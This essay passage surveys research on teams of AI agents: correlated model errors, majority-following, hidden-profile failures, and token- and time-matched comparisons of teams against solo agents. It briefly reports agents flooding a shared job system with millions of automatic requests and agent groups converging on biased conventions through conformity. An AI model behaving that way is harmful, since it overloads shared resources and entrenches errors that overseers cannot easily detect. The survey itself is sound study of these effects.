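Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, disputed these assumptions in October 2026 in a guest post on Noah Smith's blog. He agrees that more agents solve many problems faster, but thinks they do far less to make harder problems solvable. In the tests he cites, returns to larger teams were logarithmic or worse. If returns are logarithmic, going from 100 million agents to a billion helps only as much as going from one to ten. He concludes that even a billion copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

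He had already argued in his first post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Among other figures, he cites a 124-fold rise in OpenAI's token use per researcher, alongside only a 1.6-fold rise in experiments per researcher. Treating tokens as workers would give a λ of about 0.1, but tokens aren't workers, and a shortage of chips for running experiments would produce the same figures.

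Naam is right that the forecasts make assumptions about large teams that no one has shown to be true. But his own comparison is flawed, because it sets scores on hard problems, which must flatten as they approach 100 percent, against the speed of software progress, which can keep rising. AI research also includes a lot of work that many agents can do in parallel, such as trying thousands of small changes to a training method, and Naam accepts that agents are good at speeding up this work. His argument is strongest if further progress depends on rare new concepts, as he expects.

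Teams may also get better at using their members. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026), OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to pursue goals together. In Trammell's terms, this raises the ceiling. Results from agents not trained to cooperate could therefore understate what later teams can do.

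The best reply to Naam is that the agents keep improving. A better model raises q for every copy at once, and it can turn a problem that no number of agents could solve into one that a few thousand can. Smith quotes an estimate that perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress is due to AI, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The estimate is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, though it doesn't separate the effect of more agents from that of better ones. But Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

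Trammell proposes an experiment that would settle part of the dispute. Researchers would give groups of agents of different sizes the same well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group made in a fixed time. Every group would start from the same point, so ideas would be equally hard to find, and any shortfall in the larger groups would come from duplication and poor coordination.

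## Why many similar minds count for less than their number

A large group can be more reliable than its members because their mistakes partly cancel out. In 1785, the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when this happens. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each person picks the right one 60 percent of the time. A majority vote among three such people is right 65 percent of the time, a vote among 101 is right 98 percent of the time, and a vote among 1,001 is wrong less than once in a billion questions. If each person were right only 40 percent of the time, the majority would be wrong just as reliably.

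Condorcet's theorem needs what *Jury theorems* calls a competence premise, that each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and an independence premise, that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe independence as "notoriously violated". Suppose the same source misleads everyone on one question in ten. Then even a very large crowd can't be right more than 90 percent of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that under more realistic premises, large crowds still do better than small groups but remain fallible.

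### The effective number

Statisticians describe how much the members' errors overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If every pair of members has the same correlation, a group of n is worth as many fully independent minds as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A group's effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would be as accurate as the group's. If each member's estimate has an average squared error of σ², the average of n independent estimates has a squared error of σ²/n. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, it is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) instead. The part divided by n shrinks as the group grows, but the part that comes from shared mistakes stays the same, so the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out.

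| Members | Effective number if ρ = 0.01 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

Suppose a billion people guess the weight of an ox, and each is typically 100 kilograms off. If their errors were independent, the average guess would be off by about 3 grams. If the correlation between any two people's errors were 0.3, it would be off by about 55 kilograms, and asking another billion people wouldn't help.

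The formula applies to averaging judgements on the same question, not to dividing labour. Similarity is no disadvantage when a billion identical workers each test a different chemical.

Similarity does matter, though in a different way, when everyone tries the same problem and one success is enough. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems. If it has an even chance on every problem, ten copies working independently will together solve about 99.9 percent of them. If it always solves the same half and never the rest, ten copies will solve no more problems than one copy. A single copy would score the same in both cases, so its score can't be used to predict how much nine more would add.

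### Diversity and ability

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a varied group can beat a group of individually better but more similar problem-solvers. They simulated searchers moving around a circle of positions, where each position had a random score. Each searcher could check only certain distances ahead, such as 2, 5 and 11 places, and moved whenever it found a higher score. When it found none, a teammate took over from there. Teams chosen at random usually reached higher scores than teams of the best individual searchers, because the best searchers checked similar distances and got stuck in the same places.

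Hong and Page also proved a theorem about populations in which no searcher always finds the best solution, but wherever one gets stuck, somebody can make progress. If such a population is large enough, a big enough random team will almost certainly beat an equally big team of the best individuals. A very large population contains many duplicates of the best searcher, so the team of the best consists entirely of these duplicates, which all get stuck at the same points. The random team almost certainly includes someone who can help at each sticking point.

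The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial. Its assumptions already guarantee that a varied team can always get unstuck and that a team of clones can't, so it gives no reason to prefer diversity to ability in real groups, where the best experts are not clones. She is right about human teams, but a networked AI system made of copies of the best available model is much closer to the team of clones, so the comparison is less artificial for AI than for people.

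Hemmatian and colleagues conclude from research on human groups that variety helps only up to a point, after which the friction it causes outweighs the solutions it adds.

### Mistakes that people share

People who don't know the capital of Australia tend to guess Sydney, so asking more of them only produces a larger majority for the wrong city. On other questions, such as the number of sweets in a jar, their errors may have little in common. The correlation between people's errors, ρ, therefore varies with the question, but even a very small ρ matters in a crowd of a billion. If ρ is 0.01, the whole crowd is worth 100 independent people.

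Talking can make the errors more alike. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked students to estimate facts such as crime figures, then let some of them see other people's answers before answering again. Hemmatian and colleagues report that social influence narrowed the range of opinions and made people more confident without making the crowd more accurate. People usually move towards the most common answers. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that if these are biased, the answers bunch more tightly around the wrong value, which looks like growing agreement.

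Seeing other people's answers isn't always harmful. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Whether influence helped depended jointly on how far a few people dominated the network and how the first estimates were distributed.

The billion people in the thought experiment would share opinions as well as facts. The facts would make each of them better informed. But if they also adopted each other's conclusions, their remaining mistakes would be nearly identical, and averaging a billion opinions would achieve little more than asking one of them.

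### Models that make the same mistakes

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines questions that both got wrong. In a set of 71 models, two models that both missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

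Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, because two models that correctly answer a mislabelled question are counted as sharing a mistake. People also share mistakes when a wrong answer is tempting, so these results alone can't show that models are more alike than people are. But Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett's study of creative tasks, in which models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did.

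Developers often use panels of models to grade work, and several researchers have calculated how many independent judges such a panel is worth. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts had an average error correlation of 0.36, which made it worth about 2.6 independent judges. The panel still did better than any single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven families of models were worth about two independent ones.

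In the panel of 21, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those correlations, a billion judges from one family would be worth 1.9 independent judges, and a billion judges each from a different family would be worth 2.9.

Models also give similar replies to requests that have no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most replies compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The researchers also gave the models 100 open-ended requests and scored the replies for similarity in meaning, with 1 for identical replies. Replies by the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

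Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that those scores are less striking than they seem. Replies to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express quite different ideas. Jiang and colleagues also had no human replies for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. But when Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the time test with 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the 750 replies still compared time to a river. The similarity scores are hard to interpret, but there is little doubt that the models favoured one image.

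Copies of a single model can be even more alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that began building a game at the same time. Eighteen created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can translate its own code. They ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

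Identical decisions can do more harm than identical names. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they all flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all be the same model.

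### Agents that follow the majority

Agents that start with different opinions may not keep them. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia randomly assigned each agent one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time then saw what all the others had chosen and chose again, with no instruction to agree.

Let m be the share of agents that favour one option minus the share that favour the other. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent picks the first option is close to

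P(m) = ½(tanh(βm) + 1)

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the "majority force", which differs between models. If β is 0, agents ignore each other and choose at random. If β is 3, an agent picks an option with 60 percent support about 77 percent of the time. Each such choice widens the lead, so the next agent is even more likely to join the majority.

Most models followed the majority less strongly as groups grew, until agreement became practically impossible. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. At 1,000 agents, the largest group tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still followed the majority much more strongly than agreement required. These are old models, and the limit may come from difficulty reading long lists of opinions. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated part of the experiment and found that agents had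 trouble recognising a narrow majority in a long list, but always recognised a large one. If this difficulty causes the limit, showing agents a tally instead of a list might let much bigger groups agree.

Following the majority is useful when a group only needs to agree on something, such as a file format. But if a thousand agents agree because they copied each other, their agreement is no better evidence than one agent's opinion. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results don't show agents can work together on complex tasks, since the experiment had no right answer, memory or reward. His team later found that agents which behave well individually can settle into bad collective behaviour through conformity alone.

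A larger group doesn't necessarily average out a bias, either. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated populations in which pairs of agents scored points for choosing the same word. They based the simulated choices on probabilities measured in four real models. When the words were "her" and "his", two models' groups settled on "her" and the other two on "his", although single agents of all four had nearly the same preferences. In small groups, chance could determine which word won. Above a certain size, groups based on a given model chose the same word every time they reached agreement.

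### The flag game

In *Flag Game* (2026), Elizabeth Pavlova and Hidenori Tanaka, of NTT Research and Harvard, tested agents on a question with a right answer. Each agent saw a small piece of a hidden national flag and had to name the country. The agents talked in pairs and could change their answers. When all the agents were copies of GPT-4o, accuracy rose with group size up to 16 agents and then fell.

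Small groups often agreed on the wrong country, while large ones split between the right country and one with a similar flag. In one game with the French flag, four agents had too little evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

Pavlova and Tanaka explain this with a model in which agents that see a piece of evidence clearly pointing to one country keep their opinion, and the rest copy whoever they talk to. Suppose one piece in five clearly points to the right country and one in fifty to a rival. A group of four has a 41 percent chance of containing nobody with good evidence. In a group of 16, that chance falls to 3 percent, and there is only a 28 percent chance that anyone has a misleading piece. In a group of 64, the chance of a misleading piece is 73 percent, and an agent that has one will keep winning others over. In the model, this lowers average accuracy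 only if the uncertain agents also lean towards the rival country in some games.

The decline is less serious than it sounds, because the score was the average share of agents that named the right country. A group split 60 to 40 in favour of the right country scored only 60 percent, although a majority vote would have chosen it. Groups of every size also did better after talking than before. Pavlova and Tanaka call the game a toy model and warn against applying its results directly to working systems. The results do suggest that the best group size of 16 is specific to this game and this model rather than a general limit, because the best size depends on how common good and misleading evidence are.

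### Facts that only one member knows

Members can also have different knowledge and fail to use it. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of students information about candidates in a student election. Some facts went to everyone and others to only one member, so the best candidate looked best only to someone who had all the facts. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The groups mostly discussed what everyone already knew and often chose the wrong candidate. A review of later experiments, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), also found that groups spent much more time discussing shared facts than facts only one member had.

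In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave such tasks to people and AI agents. In one, four members must choose where to send people in an emergency. West City lies across a bridge, East Town lies through a tunnel, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. All four know this, so North Hill looks like the worst choice. But one member knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has stopped the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the road to North Hill.

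On three tasks of this kind, people chose correctly 12.5 percent of the time before talking and 38.5 percent afterwards. People who had all the facts from the start were right 60.4 percent of the time. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of AI agents averaged 30.1 percent, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent with all the facts.

Anthropic ran similar tests, 400 for each model, in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups of other Claude models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the shared facts misled most of the models, and discussion didn't correct the error. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The gap between models suggests that better ones may largely overcome the problem, though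 Anthropic warns that coordination doesn't automatically improve with intelligence.

The agents' main weakness was that they didn't mention what they knew. When Li and colleagues made each GPT-4.1 agent list all its facts at the start, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent. With a less drastic rule, the groups were right 80 percent of the time. Each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the favourite might be wrong, and later had to summarise the evidence before voting.

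In a group too large for anyone to read everything, agents would have to work out which facts matter before they knew the answer. For example, the river level seems unimportant until someone mentions the dam.

### Building in variety

Developers could make the agents less similar by combining different models, or by giving copies of one model different instructions, information or further training. Trammell, who proposed the ceiling on parallel research, considers the similarity of today's agents a severe limitation. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones, because people can alter an artificial network much more freely than a brain.

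Combining different models does help. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones, though it used small models that were already old. In the flag game, teams that mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone. The two models were about equally accurate on their own but made different kinds of mistakes.

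Different instructions seem to help less. When Yang and colleagues gave 16 agents different personas without changing the mix of models, the accuracy of their vote on school mathematics problems rose only from 89.7 to 92.1 percent. In the panel of 21 judges, adding a new prompt helped little compared with adding a new model family. Schaeffer and colleagues varied how they asked for metaphors, for example by telling each model to avoid the answer most models would give. Among the replies they could classify, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase.

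Variety helps only if the additional views contain something the group needs. Telling an agent to disagree can also make a group less accurate. In the hidden-profile tests, one dissenter in a group of four GPT-4.1 agents raised accuracy from 23 to 49 percent, but in a group of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, a dissenter reduced accuracy from 89 to 31 percent.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so mixing models may also become less useful as they improve. Developers would then have to create differences deliberately. Trammell expects them to do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected material. None of these experiments tested that approach.

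## What adding more AI agents does to results

A team of ten agents usually does better than one, but it uses far more computing power. Anthropic's Claude Research, a 2025 product that divides an online search among several copies of a model, did 90.2 percent better than a single copy on the company's own test. It also used 3.75 times as many tokens, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) attributes many such improvements to the extra tokens.

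### A fair comparison

To show that its members gain from working together, a team of agents has to beat two alternatives. One is a single agent that may spend as many tokens or as much money as the whole team. The other is the best result from the same number of agents working independently.

Time has to be measured separately from quality, because a solo agent must work through a large budget one step at a time. If it reaches the same answer as the team a week later, the team was faster but no better. If both have to stop after two hours, the solo agent will have used very little of its budget, so any lead the team has then may not last.

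Researchers don't need to run hundreds of groups of independent agents to find out how such groups would do. They can run one agent many times and count the successes. If s of n runs succeed, a random group of k runs includes at least one success with probability

1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent solves a puzzle in 6 of 64 runs, or 9.4 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success is 25.9 percent for three independent agents and 39.9 percent for five.

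### Teams against independent agents

That puzzle is a real computer game, FT09, and teams of five agents that could communicate solved it in all 20 attempts. It is one of the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents get no instructions and have to work out the rules, the goal and the controls by playing. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each game 64 times alone and 20 times in teams of three and of five. The team members had no assigned roles and logged their discoveries and failures in a shared folder. Each had to start with a different approach and could switch to another agent's approach only after seeing that it worked better.

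Across all the games, a team of five did about as well as 33 independent agents. But if we apply the formula to each game separately, the two groups succeed in different places:

| Game | Best of 5 independent agents | Team of 5 | Best of 33 independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 39.9% | 100% | 99.0% |
| LP85 | 0% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Two other games, on average | 7.8% | 17.5% | 51.6% |
| The remaining 21 games | 0% | 0% | 0% |
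| All 25 games | 2.2% | 8.0% | 8.1% |

The 33 independent agents make up for LP85, which a single agent never solved, with two other games that a single agent solved once each in 64 tries. If those two runs had failed, no number of independent agents could have scored above 4 percent, so the figure of 33 isn't very precise. The LP85 result is much harder to attribute to luck. A single agent failed the game 64 times in a row, and the highest success rate that reasonably fits that record is about 4.6 percent. Even at that rate, five independent agents would succeed only 21 percent of the time.

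A team of five agents used about 24 million output tokens, nearly twice as many as five independent agents. But matching the team's average with independent agents would have taken 4.9 times as many tokens as the team used. At budgets below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, independent agents did better, because the teams' gains from coordinating did not yet make up for the tokens they used to coordinate.

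*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage on 12 longer tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips and writing formal proofs. Each agent used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and worked for 12 hours while a program scored its attempts. On eight of the 12 tasks, an average team of ten scored higher than the best of ten independent agents. When 100 agents were split into ten teams, the best team beat the best of 100 independent agents on ten tasks. The largest gain came on Carleson Formalization, which involves writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. The best of the 100 independent agents scored 19.0 points out of 100 on that task, while an average team scored 23.2 and the best team scored 54.8.

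Anthropic ran a less even comparison in August 2026, in which copies of its Mythos Preview model searched 15 open-source software projects for flaws. A team of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found about three times as many flaws per token, but the independent agents were told to search only the core of each project, and about half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Within the core, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the two together found more than either did alone.

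### How large a team should be

Going from one agent to ten can improve results much more than going from ten to 100. Understanding AI reports that in the multi-agent tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which used up to 100 agents, most of the improvement came between one agent and ten. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Naam calls such returns sub-logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents helps less than the one before.

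A team can become too large. When Wang and colleagues enlarged a single team of agents, its score rose at first but fell between 64 and 100 agents on all four tasks. Ten teams of ten beat the single team of 100 on every task, by 8 to 30 percent. On two tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N separate attempts is on average

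μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On a task that involved sorting the points of a network into categories, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. The best of a hundred should therefore score about 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8, or 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92.1. Working together raises the average, and having several teams still allows for a lucky one. One team of 100 gets only a single attempt, so its size helps only if it raises the average by more than the luck it gives up.

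The model correctly predicted the winning method on 9 of the 12 tasks. It doesn't explain why the average fell between 64 and 100 agents, though large groups may settle on one approach too early. Wang and colleagues had only about 100 solo runs and ten teams of ten for each task, so at the largest budget they were comparing a single best solo result with a single best team result. That makes the result on any one task weak evidence, but the teams' lead on ten of the 12 is unlikely to be due to chance.

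The benefit of adding agents also depends on what the added agents do. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested teams that had to rebuild a computer program using only a working copy and its documentation. A lead agent could delegate planning, writing code or checking it. Adding planners kept improving the result as the team grew, because they could explore different features of the program at the same time. More than four coders didn't help, because they split the program into more files that the lead then had to fit together. More than four checkers didn't help either, because they mostly found the same things.

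Agents that edit the same code can also interfere with each other's work. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build an online fantasy game and measured what proportion of their proposed changes made it into the shared code. The proportion fell as teams grew, most steeply for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Teams of 80 agents running these models proposed 876 and 980 changes but got few of them into the shared code, often because the changes conflicted with each other. All the games were bad, with unplayable speeds and baffling controls. Anthropic didn't report how a solo agent did, so the experiment is better evidence of how the agents worked together than of whether using a team was worthwhile.

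MoltBook is the largest group of agents anyone has tested and one of the least successful. Li and colleagues found that even when its agents answered each other, discussions rarely got past a single reply, and most replies were generic or off topic. Most of the designed systems they list for comparison have fewer than 20 agents, but those agents share a task and have to respond to each other.

### One agent with the whole budget

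A team should be compared with a solo agent as well as with independent agents, since a solo agent could use the team's budget to think for longer. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Avalon-M1* with a model they had trained to work in small organisations. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists. With all eight, the model scored 39.0 percent on a test of advanced mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8 percent alone. Across 16 varied tests, the average gain was only 3.6 points, and organisations didn't help with coding.

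Most of that gain came from using more tokens, and organising the agents improved quality only a little beyond that. A single agent allowed as many tokens as the organisation achieved about four fifths of the improvement. Eight independent agents, with a final step to select among their answers, also reached similar average scores.

*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) compared a team of agents with a solo agent running the same model, Opus 5.5, on equal budgets for making software faster. With $300 each, the team made code for an AMD chip 2.13 times as fast and the solo agent made it 1.65 times as fast. In another test, both started from Mac software that the team had already made about 3.2 times as fast. With $200 each, the team sped it up by another 5.6 percent and the solo agent by 4.7 percent. The team's lead was probably larger on the AMD task because there was more left to improve, but each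 task had only one comparison, so the difference could also be chance.

In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) found no clear advantage for a team of agents over a single agent. The team had a planner, an executor that took the actions, and a critic, all running the same small model with 7 billion weights. In a text-based game about household tasks, the team succeeded on 76.9 percent of 134 tasks and the single agent on 75.4 percent, a difference of two tasks.

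Dylan and colleagues gave both sides equal numbers of model calls for improving their instructions beforehand, but in the final test the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task. The result is therefore worse for the team than the title implies, because the title suggests that both sides used equal resources. However, this team had little chance to benefit from having several members, because they took turns deciding on one action at a time. The planner and critic had almost no influence, and neither ever changed the executor's decision. The experiment is good evidence against giving a weak model several roles, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that explore different approaches in parallel.

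More time doesn't help a solo agent much once it is stuck. On the network-sorting task, Wang and colleagues' solo agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working as a team for six hours, the same number of agent-hours as one working for twelve, scored 5.4 points more than one agent did in six.

### How much time teams save

Teams have a clearer advantage in speed. With the same tokens, Avalon-M1's organisations scored about as well as the solo agent in about a third of the time, and they took just over half as long as eight independent agents. These times are calculated. On a set of longer tasks, the organisations fell behind at first while they hired and planned, but those with two or four specialists overtook the solo agent after about 24 minutes and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12 hours. In *Evolving Agent Teams*, the team used up its $200 budget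 for the Mac software in 8 hours, while the solo agent took 20.

Ord has estimated how much extra agents speed up work for teams running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Understanding AI, he puts the parallelisation exponent λ between 0.5 and 0.7, about the same as economists' estimates for human teams. If N agents finish a task N^λ times as fast as one, then

λ = log(speed-up) / log(N)

so the value follows from how long teams of different sizes take to reach the same result. The total labour grows by a factor of N^(1 − λ). At Ord's values, 100 agents would finish 10 to 25 times as fast as one agent while doing 4 to 10 times as much work in total.

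Two of the other experiments give figures near the bottom of this range or below it. An Avalon-M1 organisation of nine that finishes three times as fast as one agent would have a λ of 0.5. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026), agents planned routes for robots that must not collide, and six agents finished their search about twice as fast as one, which gives a λ of about 0.39. Both figures are rough because each comes from a single team size and the teams also found somewhat better answers.

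Understanding AI also reports that Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, doesn't expect teams to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, though he hasn't ruled out a threefold speedup. With λ between 0.5 and 0.7, tripling the speed would take 5 to 9 times as many agents, and a hundredfold increase would take 720 to 10,000 times as many. Extrapolating to teams that large is risky, because in the tests of Opus 5.5 the benefit of adding agents shrank after the first ten.

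The coding teams that Samway and colleagues tested produced better programs than a solo agent, but most took longer, and they cost three to seven times as much. When the lead agent waited for each worker to finish before continuing, a team took about 3.5 times as long as one agent. When the lead kept working in the meantime, the team took 1.4 to 3.1 times as long, depending on the instructions. With only brief instructions, however, leads that kept working sometimes acted on partial results or finished the task before their workers were done.

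### Training agents to cooperate

Until recently, most teams of AI agents used models trained to work alone. Brown said in September 2026 that messages from other agents used to distract OpenAI's reasoning models, and that cooperation was "a very difficult thing to train". Engineers compensated by writing detailed instructions that gave each agent a role. In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that developers would soon replace these instructions by training models to decide how many helpers to use and how to divide the work.

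Part of the difficulty in training a group of agents is deciding which agents to reward. If nine agents produce a good report, training should strengthen whatever helped, but it may be unclear which agents did. Training for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, avoided this problem by updating only the agent that gives the orders. For Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues used a simpler method, giving every agent the same reward based on the group's result. They also set a time limit so that working in parallel would help. Because all the agents share the same weights, each learns from what went well in any role.

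As training went on, the organisations changed how they worked. In software projects, the share of hires with a leading role rose from about 1 to 11 percent, and the share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. At first, most plans gave each agent one component of the project. Later plans more often had some agents build while others tested and reviewed. The average score on 16 tests outside the training material rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent.

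Models without the training provide the best evidence that it mattered. When Zarov and colleagues put two such models into the same kind of organisation, each did worse than it did alone on 12 of the 16 tests. One of them, Nemotron 3 Super, comes from the same base model as Avalon-M1. Someone who tested only Nemotron would have concluded that organisations usually make results worse.

A fixed hierarchy doesn't seem to improve results. In Wang and colleagues' study, teams of ten agents did worse when one agent managed the others than when all were equals. In Anthropic's game-building test, it made little difference whether the instructions appointed a chief executive, assigned roles or just told the agents to work together.

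The choice of model made a much bigger difference. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the conflicts that had held up older models, but mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, both shared code and got most of its changes accepted. Training can't be the whole explanation, though, because Sonnet 4.6 was one of the two worst models at building games together but was also the model whose teams solved LP85.

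### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the experiments held different things equal:

| Experiment | Equal for both sides | Not equal |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues' games | Number of agents, and actions allowed to each | The team used nearly twice as many tokens |
| Wang and colleagues' 12 tasks | Number of agents, and hours for each | There were 10 team results to choose from, but 100 solo results |
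| Avalon-M1 | Tokens | The team took about a third of the time |
| *Evolving Agent Teams*, Mac software | Money | The team took 8 hours instead of 20 |
| Dylan and colleagues' household game | Model calls for improving the instructions | The team made 1.8 times as many calls in the test |
| Samway and colleagues' coding teams | Model and tasks | The team cost three to seven times as much |
| Anthropic's search for flaws | Model and software projects | The team used four times as many tokens and could search more widely |

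In the last two rows, a team may do better only because it used a larger budget. The results on matched budgets are therefore the best guide to quality, and they range from no clear difference to a solid advantage for the team.

The tasks also differ in how well they divide. Ilin and Richtárik quantified this for problems where each agent owns one part of a shared solution. In each round, every agent proposes a change to its own part while the others stay fixed. Two changes can be safe to accept together only if their parts don't affect each other, so a coordinator sorts the parts into κ groups whose members don't affect each other and accepts the changes from the best group. This guarantees at least 1/κ of the sum of the gains that the proposed changes would each make alone. κ is 1 when no part affects any other, so every improvement counts. It rises to the number of agents when every part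 affects every other, and the coordinator can then safely accept only one change per round, however many agents there are.

That is a worst case, and testing the combinations can improve on it. The robot-routing team's search time fell by about 30 percent when the coordinator also accepted conflicting changes that a check had shown to work together. Agents also need to know how their choices affect others. Three agents found collision-free routes in every run when they were told about collisions with each other's robots, but rarely did without that information. The method can also get stuck when several parts must change at once before anything improves, for example when two halves of a program have to switch to a new format together. Bostrom had problems like this in mind when he doubted that a loosely connected group could solve everything.

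Samway and colleagues' results fit this account. In their main test, extra agents helped most with planning, because exploring an unknown program is easy to divide among them. In another test, the agents started with the program's file layout and a list of its functions, so they had less to explore and the pieces were already separate. In that test, extra agents helped most with writing code.

A team also has to recognise when one of its members makes progress. In Park and colleagues' games, reaching the next level shows that an agent has found something the others can build on. Their teams also did well when a program scored every attempt. In a test of command-line tasks without reliable feedback along the way, two agents working together did better than one attempt but no better than two independent attempts. The need for feedback may be why groups that only exchange opinions often do badly,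 since agents without a score may just follow the majority.

### Teams on harder problems

Most of these experiments measure how well or how fast agents do tasks that a single agent can already do at least partly. On Samway and colleagues' programs, the gains were largest on the easier tasks. If adding agents only produces the same result sooner, as the tests of Opus 5.5 mostly suggest, then Naam is right that large teams add much more speed than intelligence.

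LP85 is the clearest counterexample, probably because each level depends on lessons from earlier ones. Independent agents can't use each other's lessons, so one of them has to get through the whole game by itself, whereas in a team a different agent can make the breakthrough on each level. On 7 of the 25 games, however, communication slightly reduced how far the agents got.

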